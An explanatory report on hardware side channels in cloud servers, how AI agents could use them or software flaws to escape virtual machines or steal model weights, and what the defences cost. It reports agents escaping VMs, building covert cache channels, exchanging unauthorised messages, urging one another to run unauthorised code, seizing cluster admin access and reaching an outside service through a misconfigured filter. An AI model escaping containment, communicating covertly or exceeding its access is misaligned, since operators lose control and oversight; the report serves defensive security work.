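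Dividing a secret's size by the leak rate leaves out the time needed to prepare the attack and find the secret. That time made up most of VMScape's 18 minutes and most of L1TF Reloaded's 14 hours in Google's cloud. For small secrets, the search affects the total time far more than the leak rate does, so halving the rate would barely delay the theft.

Some attacks also fail. Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* reports a 43% success rate for the complete attack. If each failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the average time to get a key rises from 18 minutes to about 42. That delay does little to protect a key that stays in use for months.

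An attacker could divide the work among many machines, each reading a different part of the weights. At 32 bytes per second, about 12,000 channels could copy a terabyte in 30 days. Each channel would need its own vulnerable server with the right part of the weights in memory, which is implausible for an outsider renting virtual machines but less so for someone who has taken over all of a company's servers. Rinberg and colleagues consider 10,000 compromised servers that each send out one ten-thousandth of a model, possibly before anyone can react. A cap on outgoing data therefore has to apply to the whole site as well as to each server.

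A thief can compress a model's weights more than a company that needs the model to run quickly, because the thief can accept slow decompression and some retraining afterwards. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could compress weights 16- to 100-fold, which could cut a theft over the network from months to days. They shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold, and after brief retraining it had lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard test. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that figure on numerical errors in the compressed weights and did not test a restored model.

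Even at 100-fold compression, a terabyte of weights would take almost ten years to transfer at 32 bytes per second. An attacker also needs access to the weights before compressing them. Someone reading memory through a side channel receives the data in whatever form the victim stores it, so compression helps an attacker who is already inside the system much more than one who relies on a side channel.

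Finally, an attacker may not need the whole secret. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which is reasonable for a frontier model with many of its layers missing. But the weights a company adds to customise a public model may be few enough to leak in full. At 32 bytes per second, 100 megabytes would take 36 days. An attacker doesn't need a complete key either. If all but 32 bits of a 256-bit key leak, about 4 billion possibilities remain, and an ordinary computer can try them all.

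## What capable AI agents could exploit

Human researchers developed almost all the attacks described so far, some over several months. An AI agent could attempt the same attacks if it met their preconditions, such as sharing a vulnerable processor with the victim or controlling the host. How plausible such an attack is depends on the agent's access and skill, and on whether it would try.

### Agents that signalled between virtual machines

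OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes a test in which agents in separate virtual machines exchanged synthetic secrets through shared hardware. Most such channels were slow and hard to exploit, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). OpenAI had told the agents to look for weaknesses and had given some of them source code and technical documentation. It has since patched software, tightened network restrictions and added monitoring.

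The Chinese technology report 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) says that in most tests, the researchers either pointed the agents to a particular channel or gave them a way to encode messages. In one test, the researchers gave only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents worked out a channel and a code themselves. That test is the most informative because nobody would name a channel for an agent during an ordinary task. But the agents did not have to discover the principle. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that researchers had already sent data between cloud virtual machines this way. Even a slow channel can carry a key or a prearranged signal.

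These tests show that the agents could communicate through hardware when asked, not that they were inclined to. The evidence about inclination comes from the months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models left each other notes in an internal service for software packages. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments where this happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

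OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models carried over what they had learned from tasks in which they were supposed to work together. It also mentions rare cases of agents collaborating through "side channels" during training, but its examples are notes and files that agents left in external systems, not signals inside a processor.

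Some models have communicated against the rules without being asked to, and some have used hardware to communicate when instructed to. No public account describes a model using hardware to communicate against the rules on its own initiative. Software routes are easier to use, and nobody knows how often agents would look for hardware routes if an operator closed the software ones.

### The Trail of Bits trial

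In August 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped its virtual machine by exploiting software flaws, after finding a hardware route too unreliable. The security company Trail of Bits ran the trial on an ordinary Linux computer with QEMU and KVM (Dinaburg, 2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*).

The hardware attempt failed under conditions that should have helped it. The computer had an AMD Zen 3 processor, and Dinaburg had turned off Linux's protections against processor leaks. The agent also started outside the virtual machine, where it could see how the host was set up and so had more information than an agent confined to the guest would have. Dinaburg started it there because escape attempts were likely to crash the guest, and accepted the risk of cheating because a person could check the final exploit.

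This was only one attempt, and the agent that abandoned it had other options. L1TF Reloaded usually succeeded on Google's machines, so hardware attacks can be reliable. The trial is better evidence of which route an agent finds easier than of what it could do if the software routes were closed.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "too much attack surface", meaning code that an attacker can reach. Even a simulated display adds to it. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon's Firecracker, a smaller virtual machine, provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained.

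### How skilled current models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can break into simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

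AISI had given the network stronger security controls than its earlier test network and had not planted a way in. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in public deployment, so the results do not reflect how they would perform there. The result provides little information about side channels, but it suggests that a capable agent could gain access rights its operator never meant it to have, and several hardware attacks depend on such rights.

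Models have also become good at finding flaws in operating systems. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and says the agents built working exploits. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, says about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion.

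Each of these flaws lets an ordinary program take full control of the operating system it runs on. That may be enough to escape from a container, but an agent in a virtual machine would still need a way through the hypervisor or a leak that crosses the virtual machine's boundary.

Anthropic used an unreleased model to find serious flaws in other common software. Its paper *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks on the Chrome and Safari browsers and the Android, Windows and Linux operating systems. The attacks needed little or no user action.

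Irregular tests models against real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

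None of these tests directly measures whether an agent can develop a new processor attack, which requires precise timing and an understanding of undocumented hardware. OpenAI's October tests come closest, but a channel between two cooperating agents is easier to build than an attack on a victim that is not trying to send anything. An agent that can search for hours, drop failed approaches and reuse published research could still replace much of the specialist labour that L1TF Reloaded required. However skilled, it could exploit only flaws that are present in the server's processor and have not been patched.

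### What each position allows

The table lists which published attacks an agent might be able to carry out from each position. Most of these attacks also require a particular processor or a missing patch, so the agent's position alone is usually not enough.

| Agent's position | Published attacks within reach | Defence that removes a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| One guest | Transient execution attacks that leak the host's data to a guest, such as VMScape | A patched or unaffected processor; no secrets in the host program that serves the guest |
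| Several guests on one host | The attacks above; covert channels between cooperating agents; cache timing and L1TF Reloaded against other guests | Separate physical machines for workloads that must not communicate or learn about each other |
| Administrative rights on the host | Page tracking, single-stepping, ciphertext comparison and Skyfall against confidential virtual machines; Mior, if the rights include the firmware and a suitable device | No agent with control of the hypervisor or firmware on machines whose secrets it must not see |
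| No physical access, whatever its other rights | None of the attacks that need a probe or an interposer, such as WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail | Locked racks, and a human check on any request to fit hardware |

Renting a whole server prevents side-channel attacks between an agent and other customers, but the renter's own agents can still signal to each other if they run on the same machine. To prevent that, the operator has to decide which tasks must not communicate and run them on different machines. Agents that work on the same task and share files don't need this separation, because a covert channel would add little to what they can already send each other.

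When an agent is confined to one guest virtual machine, the most useful precaution is often to limit the secrets it could steal. A leak like VMScape is much less useful to the agent if the exposed host program holds no keys or passwords. The operator can take this precaution without knowing which flaw researchers will find next.

Some of the most damaging attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) require a probe fitted to a memory slot. An agent would need a person to fit it, though that person might not understand the purpose. This risk is remote for a coding agent but greater for one that schedules repairs or writes instructions for technicians. Not every attack on attestation requires physical access, since the attack on the signing keys of AMD's Milan processors used only software.

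### Agents that administer servers

An agent that runs a company's servers might start and stop virtual machines, assign them memory, read performance data and install firmware. A hostile host uses these same powers to spy on a confidential virtual machine. The agent's job already places it outside that machine, so it does not need to escape from anything first.

The threat models for SEV-SNP and TDX treat whoever controls the hypervisor as a possible adversary, whether that is a person, an intruder or a program. An AI agent that administers the hypervisor must therefore be treated as a potentially hostile host even if it has never misbehaved, and the owner of the weights has to consider what the agent could learn if it tried.

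TEEs are more valuable when AI agents administer the servers, because such an agent could read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. But in that case, anyone relying on a TEE also has to take host-side leaks more seriously.

An agent can also reach this position without anyone assigning it. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machine environments. According to OpenAI, the agents used software flaws and stolen credentials, not hardware attacks. Even so, a company assessing its confidential virtual machines cannot assume that agents confined to guests will stay there.

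Cloud companies guard against dishonest administrators partly with background checks and by dividing sensitive powers between people. Both measures work less well for agents. Two copies of one model are likely to have the same tendencies, so they check each other less effectively than two employees would. OpenAI also found that agents in the July incident did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another posted a message telling it to go ahead.

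A better precaution is to give an agent only the rights its duties require. An agent that restarts failed services does not need to control interrupts, memory allocation or firmware settings. It could use a limited tool to perform approved actions, and a person could keep the rights that would let the agent observe a confidential guest closely. This takes work, because an engineer first has to find out which rights each duty requires.

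### Whether hardware leaks are a distraction

The argument that hardware leaks are a distraction rests largely on cost. If a Linux flaw costs about $1,280 to find, an attacker has little reason to spend months looking for one in a processor. An agent that can take over the host or get online also has little use for a slow cache side channel, and OpenAI's agents had these easier options even in the October tests. DIGIT reports that they combined software flaws to escape microVMs and found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave the training systems limited internet connectivity.

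Ordinary mistakes may take even less effort to exploit. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS filter. The model was doing an ordinary search exercise, and nobody had asked it to test the network. According to DIGIT, monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours after the first connection. A faster shutdown would have helped more in this case than a better-isolated processor.

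In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green recounts how the defences failed before the July break-in. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. The security team acted in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service, but rebuilt the service without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. Green notes that Anthropic found similar incidents of its own. Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

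These incidents support spending first on patches, configuration and people who respond to alarms. They do not show that hardware leaks will stay unimportant, because the agents involved did not need to exploit them.

The opposing argument is that hardware leaks will matter more as software improves. Models that find flaws can also write the patches, as in OpenAI's Linux project, and the company has worked with the maintainers of gVisor and other isolation tools to fix what its agents found. Operators can also switch to virtual machine software with less code to attack. Hardware is slower to repair, because some leaks last until the owner replaces the chip. If software attacks become harder while models get better at hardware attacks, agents will eventually find the hardware attacks easier.

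In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor for confining dangerous models. In the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, they warn that a rogue AI might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it. Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes the design as disconnected from networks, enforced by hardware and equipped with fail-safes, much like the containment structure of a nuclear plant. The proposal is evidence that specialists think this risk is worth preparing for, but it doesn't show what agents can do.

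How soon hardware becomes the easier route depends on how fast software runs out of flaws. The Trail of Bits trial is discouraging on that point because each update made escape harder but didn't prevent it. Dinaburg counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before it fully worked. The agent began with publicly known flaws. After an update, it used flaws that developers had fixed but that remained in the computer's version of Linux. When Dinaburg installed the latest code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and found several unreported flaws.

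OpenAI likewise found that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities, so code that one model has searched may still contain flaws that the next can find. Fixes also take time to reach machines. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in the open-source project behind most server firmware and warns that the fix could take months to reach the servers in use. Mior requires control of firmware, among other things, so software flaws and hardware attacks are less separate than either side of the dispute implies.

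Software flaws will probably remain an easier way than side channels for an agent to escape from a virtual machine for some time. An operator with a limited budget should first address those flaws, exposed credentials, and permissive network rules.

Hardware leaks already deserve attention in two other cases. The first is when an operator needs agents on the same server to stay independent, for example because one checks another's work. Even if every software flaw were fixed, the shared cache could still leak information between them. The second is when a confidential virtual machine protects model weights from an administrator. The administrator already controls the host's software, so hardware leaks are a large part of the remaining risk.

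Both sides of the dispute focus on access, and neither addresses why an agent would attack its container. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A more useful test of the hardware question would give a capable agent an ordinary task inside a small, fully patched virtual machine, with no permitted connections and no instruction to look for a way out. This would show whether the agent looks for a hardware channel and whether it can find one.

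## What the defences cost and what they leave open

The hardware-leak defences with the least overhead clear one part of the processor when it switches between programs. They slow most workloads by a few percent and stop only the leaks they were designed for. The broadest defence gives each workload its own machine, which can multiply hardware costs. Confidential computing has an overhead between these two, but its published figures cover encryption and access control, not resistance to side channels.

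### Clearing the processor's state

Linux's fix for VMScape clears the branch predictor before QEMU runs. Linux Journal's *VMScape* reports that this adds about 1% overhead for light workloads and 5% or more for workloads that use disks and networks heavily. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports overhead of up to 51% under intensive disk or network use, but that figure is second-hand and describes a worst case, so most servers should slow down far less.

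The slowdown varies widely because it depends on how often QEMU runs. According to the text of the Linux patch, as given in Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300*, workloads that often switch between the hypervisor and ordinary host programs will slow down the most. If clearing the predictor and letting it relearn took 5 microseconds, a guest that needed QEMU 2,000 times a second would lose 1% of its time, and one that needed it 100,000 times a second would lose half. An operator can reduce the slowdown by having the kernel or the hardware handle disk and network requests, because Linux skips the clearing when QEMU does not run.

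Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that clearing the whole predictor works on every affected Intel chip, but that other measures may be faster on some generations. On some newer chips, for example, Linux can erase just the history of recent branches. According to Linux kernel documentation, earlier flaws mean that some machines already clear the predictor every time a guest stops. Defending against VMScape should not slow those machines any further.

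The combined slowdown from the fixes for earlier flaws is much larger. *Quarantine* (Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues, 2023) measured it with LMbench, which times basic operating-system operations, on an Intel Xeon Silver 4110 running Ubuntu 20.04. With Ubuntu's default protections on, operations took almost twice as long on average as with no protections. The simplest request to the kernel took eight times as long, while checking 500 open files took 9% longer.

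LMbench overstates the slowdown for most programs, because it does little except call the kernel. If a program spends 5% of its time in the kernel and that part takes twice as long, the whole program slows by 5%. A model multiplying matrices would probably slow by about that much or less. An agent that compiles code and opens thousands of small files would slow more. The researchers expected lower but still substantial overheads on newer processors.

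The default protections were also incomplete. For several of the flaws, the full fix included turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), and kernel developers judged the complete set of fixes too slow to use. Later attacks broke some fixes that had been considered complete, including one of Intel's hardware controls on the branch predictor.

### Keeping other workloads off the core

Turning SMT off stops leaks between two threads running on one core at the same time, but not between programs that take turns on the core or between cores that share a cache.

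The performance lost by turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT) depends on how much work the second thread was doing. If two threads together complete 25% more work than one alone, turning SMT off loses 20% of the core's output. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 comparison from ETH Zurich, TDX guests running language models on a CPU were faster with SMT off, because PyTorch used only one thread per core by default. The owner of such a model may therefore lose no performance by requiring SMT to be off before releasing a key. A server full of agents running many small programs would probably lose more.

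Core scheduling keeps SMT on but lets two tasks share a core only if they trust each other. ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, uses it to separate Android apps from the rest of the system and from each other. Capacity is lost when a hardware thread sits idle because no trusted task is available to run on it. If an operator gives each agent a microVM with one virtual processor and no two agents trust each other, half the hardware threads are always idle, and core scheduling provides no more capacity than turning SMT off. With two virtual processors per microVM, both threads of a core can run if the agent has enough work for them.

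Core scheduling leaves a gap around the kernel, and L1TF Reloaded exploited the equivalent gap on cloud servers. ChromeOS's developers called the gap "mostly theoretical", which may be fair for a laptop.

AWS goes further on most of its virtual machines by assigning whole cores to one customer for as long as the virtual machine runs, so customers don't take turns on those cores. Its cheaper "burstable" machines can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the previous customer's state at each switch. Customers who pay for fixed cores do not have to rely on that clearing being complete.

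*Quarantine* applies the same idea to the hypervisor. Guests run on one set of cores and almost all of the hypervisor runs on another. A small piece of code on the guest's core passes requests to the hypervisor's cores. This separation slowed LMbench by 11.2% on average, far less than Ubuntu's default fixes did, and stopped 24 of the 27 known transient execution attacks on Intel processors. Hertogh and colleagues also divided the last-level cache, which all the cores share, to make attacks between cores harder.

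The 11.2% figure is not enough to estimate a cloud company's costs. The published evaluation does not show how the design performs with several guests on one machine, and the cores reserved for the hypervisor cannot run customers' work. Reserving 4 of 64 cores, for example, would remove about 6% of the machine's capacity before any slowdown.

### Dividing caches and separating time

An operating system can divide a shared cache between workloads by choosing where in memory each workload's data goes, a technique called cache colouring. Data's location in memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, so workloads whose memory maps to different parts cannot displace each other's data.

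Dividing the cache among workloads leaves each with a smaller cache, and often a fixed share of memory to match. With eight equal parts, a workload gets an eighth of the cache even when the other seven workloads are idle. A program whose data still fits loses little speed, while one that needed the whole cache has to fetch from the memory chips much more often.

Cloud customers can get a similar result by renting a larger machine. According to AWS, a virtual machine half the size of the largest one fills a whole processor on a typical two-processor Intel server, so a customer who pays for half the server shares that processor's last-level cache with nobody else.

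Partitioning protects a guest only from other guests, since a hostile host controls the partitions and can use them as a side channel.

With time protection, the kernel partitions whatever programs use at the same time and clears whatever they use in turn. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that operating systems should prevent timing leaks as a basic duty, just as they prevent unauthorised memory access, and describes a version for the small seL4 kernel on Arm and x86 processors.

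Clearing can itself leak information, because it may take longer if the previous program left more behind. The kernel therefore has to start the next program at a fixed time, late enough to cover the slowest case. If the slowest case took 100 microseconds, a system that switches programs every 10 milliseconds would lose 1% of its time, and one that switches every millisecond would lose 10%. Each program also starts with empty caches, which slows it down further.

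A kernel can clear only the processor state that the hardware provides a way to clear. *fence.t.s* (2024) adds an instruction for clearing such state to OpenC910, an open-source processor core. In the tests, one program signalled a secret by displacing varying amounts of cached data while a second program timed its own work. Without the instruction, the second program's timings varied with the secret. When the seL4 kernel ran the instruction at every switch between programs, this variation disappeared for every component tested. The instruction dealt only with leaks inside the core, so the researchers also had seL4 colour the cache outside the core.

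A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than tests of selected components. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* describes time protection in a form that connects to the existing proof that seL4 has no storage channels. Such a proof is reliable only if its description of the hardware is accurate, and chipmakers do not publish full details of their processors. Cloud companies also run much larger hypervisors than seL4, so time protection is far from being available to their customers.

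### A separate machine for each trust group

Dedicated machines stop leaks between customers without anyone having to know which part of the processor leaks. But they leave hardware idle, and how much depends heavily on how finely the operator divides the agents.

Take a company that runs 1,000 agents at once, each using one core on average. Its servers have 64 cores, and it keeps average use at or below 70% to leave room for busy periods, which gives 44.8 usable cores per server. Each trust group needs its own whole number of servers:

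servers for a group = cores the group uses ÷ 44.8, rounded up

| Who may share a server | Servers needed | Average use | Hardware compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 agents | 23 | 68% | 1 |
| Agents in the same group of 100 | 30 | 52% | 1.3 times |
| Agents in the same group of 20 | 50 | 31% | 2.2 times |
| No two agents | 1,000 | 1.6% | 43 times |

Strict separation requires fewer cores when servers are smaller. If every agent had its own four-core machine, the company would need 4,000 cores instead of 1,472, or 2.7 times as many. The example leaves out memory, which may run out before the cores do, and assumes the groups are equally busy.

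Most companies can afford to group agents by task or customer, but not to give each agent a full-sized server. An operator might reserve the strictest separation for a few cases, such as an agent that checks another agent's work.

AWS sells this separation as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts. Neither stops leaks to the cloud company, which still runs the hypervisor. A dedicated machine may help a hostile operator, because no other customers' workloads disturb the measurements. An AI company can remove the outside operator only by running its own servers, and it must then trust its own administrators.

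### What confidential inference costs

The ETH Zurich comparison measured Llama 2 inside Intel's two kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE) and on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The Intel results below come from Xeon Gold 6530 processors.

| Setup | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SGX enclave, one processor | 4.8–6.2% | The same server without virtualisation |
| TDX guest, one processor | 5.5–10.7% | The same server without virtualisation |
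| TDX guest, two processors | 12.1–23.8% | The same server without virtualisation |
| SGX enclave, two processors | Up to 230% | The same server without virtualisation |
| One H100 GPU | 4.4–7.5% | An ordinary virtual machine with the same GPU |

The rows have different baselines. Part of TDX's overhead comes from running a virtual machine at all, and TDX was only 3.0% to 7.0% slower than an ordinary virtual machine. A company that already uses virtual machines should expect a slowdown closer to that range.

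Performance was much worse with two processors, partly because the hardware encrypts all data that passes between them. The software also ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use, so programs often had to fetch data from the other processor's memory. Better software could fix the memory placement but not the slowdown from encryption. Both problems affected the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which did not fit in one processor's memory.

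On a faster Xeon, TDX's overhead fell to about 2% when the model processed 64 requests together, because the processor did more calculation for each piece of data it decrypted. Larger batches and longer inputs also helped on the H100, where the main sources of overhead were encrypted transfers from the processor and the time taken to start each operation.

The single-GPU result is weak evidence about frontier models, which run on many GPUs at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites earlier measurements in which confidential H100 machines exchanged data at no more than 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. The H100 also does not encrypt NVLink, so protected data has to travel between GPUs through the host. Blackwell GPUs do encrypt it, but the researchers expected the encryption to reduce performance noticeably. NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of its Protected PCIe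 mode for the sake of performance, which supports that expectation.

Small models may be cheapest to run on a CPU. At 2025 cloud prices, generating text in small batches cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 GPU as on a TDX CPU, though the costs evened out at a batch of 128 requests. However, most of the attacks that recovered prompts from TEEs worked on models running on the CPU, so a company that chooses the cheaper option for private prompts may get the one with more known leaks.

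In principle, homomorphic encryption avoids this problem, because the server computes on encrypted data and never holds the plaintext. According to the same comparison, it can slow computation by up to 10,000 times. At that rate, a reply that normally takes one second would take almost three hours.

### Fresh encryption and hidden access patterns

Intel's current server chips lack the tree of counters that protected the original SGX from bus probes and replayed data, so the overhead of that protection for a large model has to be estimated.

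Suppose each record of counters covers eight blocks of memory, and each record one level up covers eight records below it. A model that reads its weights in order then needs one extra record for every eight blocks, another for every 64, and so on:

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ... = 1/7

The tree would add about 14% to memory traffic. A language model that spends most of its time waiting for memory, as language models often do, would run about 12% slower. Programs that read from scattered memory addresses would slow down more, because each read could need a new record at every level of the tree. The tree would also increase memory use by about a seventh, before counting any integrity codes.

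A chip designed for AI might have less overhead. Weights rarely change once a server has loaded them, so a single counter could cover a whole model, and only keys and working data would need the full tree. This would not hide which addresses the processor reads.

Hiding the addresses with oblivious RAM adds more overhead. Path ORAM, a common design, stores the data in a tree and, for each request, reads and rewrites a whole path from root to leaf. For one gigabyte of data in four-kilobyte blocks, with four blocks at each node, each request reads 76 blocks and writes 76 back. Accessing every weight this way would make a large model too slow to use.

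A basic language model needs this protection mainly for the table in which it looks up each token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the table takes up about one of the model's 16 gigabytes. Reading the entire table for every token would hide which row the model used and add roughly 7% to the memory traffic. One pass could also serve a whole batch.

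### Padding, batching and fixed-time replies

Padding hides the size of each packet on the network, and for text it adds little traffic. If a token averages four characters and the service pads each one to 32 bytes, a 400-token reply grows from 1.6 to 12.8 kilobytes, which is smaller than most images on a web page. An observer can still count the packets and time the gaps between them.

Sending tokens in groups gives an observer less precise timing information. A model that produces 50 tokens a second could send ten at a time, so the user would see new text five times a second. For a 400-token reply, an observer would get 40 packets instead of 400, but could still estimate the reply's length.

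Hiding a reply's length takes more padding. If replies average 300 tokens and the service pads them all to 2,000, it sends almost seven times as much data. Padding each reply to the next of a few set lengths sends less data but hides less. For replies spread evenly between 256 and 512 tokens, padding to 512 adds a third to the total, and an observer learns only that the reply fell in that range.

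The service can also send text at a fixed pace, which hides timing variations caused by techniques such as speculative decoding. *Confidential LLM Inference* uses 200 milliseconds per word as a typical reading speed. At that pace, a 300-word answer takes a minute, although the model might finish it in eight seconds. Someone reading along would barely notice the delay, but an agent waiting for the answer would lose most of its speed. A faster fixed pace would shorten the wait, as long as the model could always keep up.

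The server can mislead a network observer by sending dummy packets, which requires no extra computation. A hostile host, or someone measuring power use, could still tell that the GPU was idle. The GPU would have to process dummy tokens to mislead them, so the seven-fold padding would apply to computing time as well as bandwidth.

Processing different users' requests in one batch can leak data between them, but batching each user's requests separately wastes capacity. In the ETH Zurich tests, the throughput of Llama 2 7B on a CPU kept rising until the batch reached 64 requests in one number format and about 512 in another. Few individual users send enough requests to fill batches that large.

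### Fixes that arrive late

A fix for a processor leak may have to pass through the chipmaker, the server maker, the cloud company, the maker of the guest's operating system and finally the customer. The machine can stay exposed until the last of them has acted.

VMScape shows how delays in disclosure add up. According to Linux Adictos, the researchers told AMD and Intel about the flaw on June 7, 2025, and everyone involved kept it secret until September 11. In mid-November, a subscriber to a leading open-source security mailing list, who had learned of the flaw at work from an Ubuntu security notice, asked why nobody had mentioned it there. Solar Designer replied that processor flaws typically stay secret much longer than the 14 days allowed by the private list for Linux distributions, and that news usually reaches the public list through the Xen project. Xen was not vulnerable to VMScape,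 so it had no reason to send a warning.

The fixes for AMD's Turin processors came sixteen months after the original disclosure, and many customers then had to wait for their operating system vendor. The Hacker News reports that Google listed no steps for those customers to take in the meantime. Google also did not say how to tell when a virtual machine had received the updated processor information that the patch depends on. The restart that follows interrupts any agent in the middle of a long task.

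An operator can shorten the last steps by keeping agents' tasks short or saving their progress often, so that a restart loses little work. An operator that runs its own servers doesn't have to wait for a cloud company, but it has to get firmware from the server maker and install it. A company with very sensitive workloads could also keep some spare capacity on a different make of processor and move those workloads there while it waits.

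### Known leaks and unknown ones

Clearing the branch predictor does not stop leaks from other parts of the chip. VUSec, the Amsterdam group behind L1TF Reloaded, argues that the fixes for older processors likewise block particular attacks but leave the underlying cause in place. *SKYFALL*, a recent example, exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws.

Broader defences remove something that a whole class of attacks needs. Amazon, for example, keeps customers' memory out of its hypervisor's reach, which protected their data from L1TF Reloaded.

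| Defence | Undiscovered leaks it should stop | Undiscovered leaks it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the branch predictor | Others that rely on the same predictor records | Leaks from any other part of the processor |
| Turning SMT off, or core scheduling | Leaks between distrusting guests that need to run on one core at the same time | Leaks between guests that take turns, or between cores |
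| Separate cores for guests and hypervisor | Most leaks within a core | Leaks between cores |
| Time protection | Leaks through anything the kernel can divide or clear | Leaks through parts that the processor does not let it clear |
| Dedicated machines | Leaks between customers inside a server | Leaks to the operator, or between one customer's own agents |
| Padding and a fixed pace | Leaks through the size and timing of network traffic | Leaks inside the server |

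The table omits confidential computing because it is the boundary that many of these leaks cross. It blocks direct reading of memory, even through undiscovered software flaws in the host, but an undiscovered side channel may still leak data.

Machines still need patches even with the broad defences in place. An agent on a dedicated but unpatched machine could use VMScape to steal any keys held by the host program that serves it.
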